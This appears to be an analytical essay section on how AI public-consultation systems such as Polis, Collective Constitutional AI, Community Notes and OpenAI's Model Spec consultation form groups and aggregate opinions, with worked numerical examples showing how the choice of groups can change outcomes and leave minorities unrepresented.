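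A direct test of how the choice of groups affects a model would keep the raters and their ratings the same and change only the list of groups. Researchers could train one model with separate groups for language and religion, a second with groups added for each combination of the two, and a third with random groups of the same sizes. All the raters, including those who belonged to no group on the list, would then judge all three models without knowing which was which. None of the experiments described here does this.

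## How public-input systems have drawn their groups

Organisations that consult the public about AI have to decide whether and how to group people before researchers have tested how different lists of groups affect a model. They then have to combine what people want. Some have based the groups on participants' votes, some have used countries or political labels, and OpenAI treated everyone as a single group.

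### From votes to opinion groups in Polis

Polis is open-source software for online consultations. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. The software doesn't need to know anyone's religion, language or ethnicity. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it turns the votes into groups:

1. Polis arranges the votes in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone has not voted on a statement, Polis fills in the average vote of those who have. It removes anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
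2. It reduces each row to two numbers using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a map, close to people who voted similarly. The filled-in averages pull people who voted on few statements towards the centre, so Polis moves them outwards to compensate.
3. It sorts the points into opinion groups with *k-means*, a clustering method that places each point in the group whose centre is nearest. The method needs to know how many groups to make. Polis tries two, three, four and five, and picks the number that best keeps people close to their own group and far from the others.
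4. It gives each statement a score for *group-informed consensus*, which is high only if every group tends to agree with the statement.

To calculate the score, Polis estimates the agreement rate in each group and multiplies the rates together. If *N* members of a group have voted on a statement and *A* of them agree, the estimated rate is

(1 + A) / (2 + N)

The added 1 and 2 pull the rate towards one half when there are few votes. If 300 members vote and all agree, the rate is 0.997. If only three vote and all agree, it is 0.8, so a very small group can lower a statement's score by a fifth even when every voter in it agrees.

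Polis multiplies the groups' agreement rates, which gives each group something close to a veto. A statement with 95 per cent agreement in one group and 5 per cent in another scores less than 0.05, even if the group in favour is ten times as large. Polis also puts each person in only one group, so nobody counts twice for belonging to several.

Public-input systems can leave out some people and opinions when they draw groups. In 2015, facilitators in Taiwan used Polis to consult the public about regulating Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, but only 1,238 remained after moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes. Polis's two-dimensional map of the votes captured 22 per cent of the variation along its main direction and 6.2 per cent along the other. Polis therefore drew the groups from a map that left out more than 70 per cent of the variation, though some of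 that was presumably noise.

Polis found one group in favour of Uber and another against it. Both groups wanted fair regulation and thought drivers should have liability insurance. A facilitator who looked only at the dispute over Uber could have missed this agreement.

Polis always looks for at least two groups, so it will divide even a public that mostly agrees. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind the software, acknowledges on its page *Opinion Group* that there is no one right way to find these groups. That fits Kleinberg's theorem, under which no clustering method suits every purpose. The page adds that someone could define the groups without an algorithm, using people's votes on a few hand-picked statements.

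### How the number of groups changes the winner

Suppose Polis finds two opinion groups and compares statements S and T. The table ignores smoothing.

| | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Score with two groups | Score if group 2 splits into identical halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement S | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Statement T | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.294 |

With two groups, S wins. If Polis divides group 2 into two halves that each vote exactly as the whole group did, it multiplies by that group's rate twice and T wins, even though nobody has changed a vote. Splitting a group has the same effect when groups are averaged with equal weights.

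In Polis, the best number of groups can change as votes come in. Small and colleagues found that it could switch briefly, especially early in a conversation, so Polis adopts a new number only after finding it best at least four times in a row. This stops the display from flickering, but a few late votes on one topic can still change the number of groups, and with it the ranking of statements on every other topic.

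More groups also make any fixed pass mark harder to reach. A statement with 86 per cent agreement in every group scores 0.74 with two groups, 0.64 with three and 0.47 with five.

One repair would raise each group's agreement rate to the power of its share of the participants. Splitting a group into identical halves would then leave every score unchanged, but small groups would lose most of their protection. Suppose a tenth of the participants form a group in which 10 per cent agree with a statement, while 90 per cent of everyone else agrees. Polis would score the statement at 0.09, and the repaired formula would score it at 0.72.

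Statements could also be ranked by their lowest rate in any group, much as Chakraborty and colleagues train for the worst-off group. Splitting a group into parts with identical rates would not change this ranking either, but each statement's rank would depend only on its least supportive group. T would win with or without the split, because its lowest rate is 0.6 and S's is 0.5.

### Writing principles for a model with Polis

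Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on principles from the public. According to Anthropic's post on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, they considered recruiting through existing communities, starting with networks such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They instead chose a sample of 1,002 American adults, meant to be representative by age, gender, income and geography. They could not include race because they relied on a survey company's tools for tracking demographics.

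They also screened people for familiarity with AI. To take part, people had to pick generative AI from a list of topics they had recently discussed with friends or family, and again from a list of topics they had read about in the news. In pilots without this filter, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the consultation easier to run by excluding some of the public it was supposed to represent. *Collective Constitutional AI* assumes that this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42 per cent had not, and the filter was stricter than having heard of ChatGPT, because it required people to have both read about generative AI and discussed it.

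The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, which left 275. Even if every vote had been on one of those 275, the votes would have filled only 14 per cent of the grid of participants by statements, and averages filled the rest.

Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the principles Anthropic already used, then took the public's statements in descending order of group-informed consensus until they also had 95 ideas. The last statement they took scored 0.723, which two groups could reach with about 85 per cent agreement in each. Because the number of ideas was fixed at 95, a different number of opinion groups could only have changed which ideas they kept.

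They also merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people submitted it. Anthropic says it is unsure whether this was right, since keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion.

Participants agreed about most statements. On an index from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. But the selection method removed statements that divided the groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving out both doesn't make the model neutral, because it still has to respond when a user asks whether vaccination should be compulsory. Its other principles and training data will determine the response. Keeping only common ground prevents either group from imposing its view on the other, but it leaves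 the developer to decide the questions they disagree about.

### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics.

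On OpinionQA, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because the public's principles stressed impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. A model can therefore follow the principles people say they want for an AI system while giving answers that are less representative of their opinions.

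The evidence on harm is mixed. Raters compared the models in conversation, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, which rank competitors by who beats whom. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public model scored 22 points lower on harmlessness, a barely statistically significant difference. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

These results don't show what difference it made to divide participants into opinion groups. They compare a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on a company's, so they can't separate the effect of consulting people from the effect of dividing them into two groups. A third model, trained on the statements with the most votes overall, would have helped separate these effects. The published evaluations also don't show whether members of either opinion group preferred the model trained on the public's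 principles.

The experiment had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it released. The paper ranks democratic processes from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where it hands over a whole area of decisions, including how to make them. At level 1, the public's recommendations inform the company, but it can interpret them as it wishes, so it decides how much any group's agreement matters, however carefully it has drawn the groups.

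### Community Notes and a single spectrum

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, looks for agreement between opposing sides without sorting people into groups. Users write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Weyl and colleagues cite it alongside Polis as a prominent system for finding what unites divided communities. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022, when the feature was called Birdwatch. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

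average + generosity(u) + helpfulness(n) + position(u) × slant(n)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings. Someone who rates everything highly gets a high generosity score. Users who tend to like the same notes get similar positions on a line, which roughly corresponds to left and right in politics. A note that appeals mainly to one end of the line has a strong slant. The algorithm attributes that appeal to the slant, so the appeal adds little to the note's helpfulness score. Only notes with a high enough helpfulness score appear publicly.

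Suppose the algorithm places four-fifths of raters at −1 and the rest at +1, and all are equally generous. At −1, 95 per cent find note A helpful, but at +1 only 25 per cent do. At both positions, 70 per cent find note B helpful. Overall, 81 per cent of raters find A helpful and 70 per cent B. But a note's helpfulness score reflects the rating expected from a rater at zero, which is 60 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B, so B ranks higher.

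Since there are no groups, nobody can change the result by splitting one, but the result does depend on where zero is. If zero were halfway between the larger side and the midpoint, A's expected rating would be 77.5 per cent and A would rank higher.

A single line also misses any disagreement that is unrelated to people's position on it. Suppose a tenth of the raters on the left and a tenth on the right are nurses, and a note makes a medical claim that 90 per cent of other raters find helpful but only 10 per cent of nurses do. On each side, 82 per cent of raters find the note helpful, so it appears to unite them. Yet most nurses, the raters most likely to recognise a medical error, reject it. Nurses are an epistemic community here, and the line doesn't capture what distinguishes them. A second dimension could capture their disagreement but would always leave out others.

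### One crowd at OpenAI

OpenAI pooled the responses of everyone who took part in its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec. It found that participants' disagreements with the document clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers wrote some of the proposed changes after reading the participants' reasons, and a model generated and tested others.

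OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the document's highest-ranking rules. It suggested that future work could produce several default behaviours, each reflecting a different perspective. Someone would then have to decide how many perspectives deserve a default, and which ones.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published data from the same consultation in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The data include about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria, and the researchers prepared others in advance. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. A shorter version leaves out conflicting criteria, keeping up to four compatible ones per prompt that participants rated highly. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases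 of the dominant perspectives among participants.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full list of criteria, one requires the model to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires it to include relevant Islamic context. The shorter list requires a neutral tone, cited facts, some mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but doesn't mention Islam. If Muslim participants tended to want that context, pooling removed a community's view, but the criteria alone don't show who wanted it.

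The scoring rule for the full version is more favorable to criteria that only one person rated. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Each criterion that a participant wrote was shown only to that participant, so it has one rater and a multiplier of 1. A criterion with 16 raters has a multiplier of 2. One person's criterion therefore gets half the weight of a criterion that 16 people rated equally highly, whereas multiplying by the number of raters would give it a sixteenth.

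Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on new answers with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores put about 75 per cent of the pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking. Averaging cancels careless ratings, which accounts for some of the gap, but it also hides real disagreement. The researchers recommend reporting results for subgroups when a prompt divides people, although they report their own results for the whole crowd or for returning and new participants.

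### Countries and political labels

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs regular international consultations. Its *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, with one company supplying participants' demographic data and another the discussion software. The organisation ran six consultations in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, according to *Democracy and AI*, its review of that year. It uses stratified sampling, which sets how many people to recruit from each part of a population.

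Here the groups come from the recruiters' categories, not participants' answers. Organizers can therefore notice that a country is missing, which Polis could never show from votes alone. But the sample from each country is small. In one round, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country. Even if 14 people are a random sample and half of them agree with something, the usual margin of error is about 26 percentage points. One round can support some conclusions about the whole sample, or perhaps a large region, but very few about a single country such as Senegal.

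The headline results combine all participants. For example, 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The review says that preferences also differed by region, culture and lived experience, but gives no figures. It lists Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the organisations that used the findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations. This is the organisation's own account, and it doesn't name any model that changed because of the dialogues. For 2026, the organisation planned to follow the same people over time and publish an annual index of public trust.

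In the United States, the organisation has also used political labels. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to define political bias in AI systems, producing 107 criteria for evaluating models. According to the review, consensus across the political groups exceeded 70 per cent. Because the groups were named in advance, readers can easily see which ones had to agree. However, the figure does not show the views of people who fit the labels badly, such as a voter who is conservative about religion and liberal about welfare.

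The data can also show how well a model stands in for a group. Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, describes tests of whether language models can predict the answers of particular demographic groups. These tests need declared categories, because a developer can't check whether a model misrepresents older women in Kenya without knowing which participants belong to that group.

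### Opinion groups and communities with a history

The best argument for opinion groups is that nobody has to assign anyone an identity. A Catholic who thinks the Church should ordain women can join the people who agree with her, instead of having her view averaged with those of other Catholics. People whose community is on no official list can still form a group by voting alike. The organisers don't need to record anyone's religion, and no spokesman can claim to speak for the members. This answers several of Sen's and Brubaker's objections to dealing with people through fixed identities.

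But the groups depend on which statements people happened to vote on. Suppose 200 people vote on 20 statements. Ten are about tax, and half the people agree with all ten while the other half disagree with all ten. Eight are about the environment, and people again split evenly, but independently of their views on tax. The last two are about services in Welsh, and the 20 Welsh speakers vote one way while everyone else votes the other. Five Welsh speakers hold each of the four combinations of views on tax and the environment.

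Principal components analysis ranks the topics by how much variation they produce. A statement that splits people evenly has a variance of 1, so the ten tax statements contribute 10 and the eight environment statements contribute 8. A statement that splits people 10 to 90 per cent has a variance of 0.36, so the two Welsh statements contribute 0.72. The two-dimensional map therefore shows tax and the environment, and Polis finds four groups of 50 people with five Welsh speakers in each.

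If one of the Welsh statements is that the assistant should answer only in English, and only the Welsh speakers disagree, 90 per cent of each group supports it. Without smoothing, it scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If Welsh speakers had been one group and everyone else another, it would have scored zero. The formula is meant to protect minorities, but it doesn't protect Welsh speakers here because the map didn't show them as a group.

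The Welsh speakers could appear on the map if people submitted more statements about Welsh. With 23 such statements, on which everyone voted along the same lines, the topic would contribute 8.28 and displace the environment. Whether a community appears can therefore depend on how many statements its members write and how many the moderators remove as duplicates. Small and colleagues encourage moderators to remove repeated statements, which saves participants' time but could keep a small community off the map.

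The wording of a complaint can also affect whether it divides or unites people. In the Uber consultation, the group opposed to Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but it did not dispute that taxi services could improve. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the funded teams found public opinion changing frequently, even from one day to the next. A person could therefore move from one opinion group to another within a week without joining or leaving any community.

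An opinion group also can't object collectively, as a community with institutions can. Its members may never have met, and they have no officers, meeting place or shared memory of earlier decisions. If Anthropic had misread what one of its two opinion groups wanted, no organisation could have complained on that group's behalf. Taxi drivers in Taiwan, by contrast, could object through an association whether or not Polis put them all in the same group.

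The facilitators in Taiwan used declared groups as well as opinion groups. They invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and advertised to reach people of different regions and genders, before Polis grouped participants by their votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* likewise recruited by demographic category and analysed by opinion. Both used declared groups to decide whom to recruit, but not to measure agreement.

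After choosing statements by opinion group, a developer could check how people in each declared community had voted on them. In the example, this would show that every Welsh speaker had rejected a statement with 90 per cent support. The developer would need to ask people about their language, and answering should be voluntary. The check also requires enough people from each community, which 14 participants per country would rarely provide. Someone would still have to decide whether to respond to the Welsh speakers' objection by dropping the statement, rewording it, or adding a setting that lets each user choose a language.
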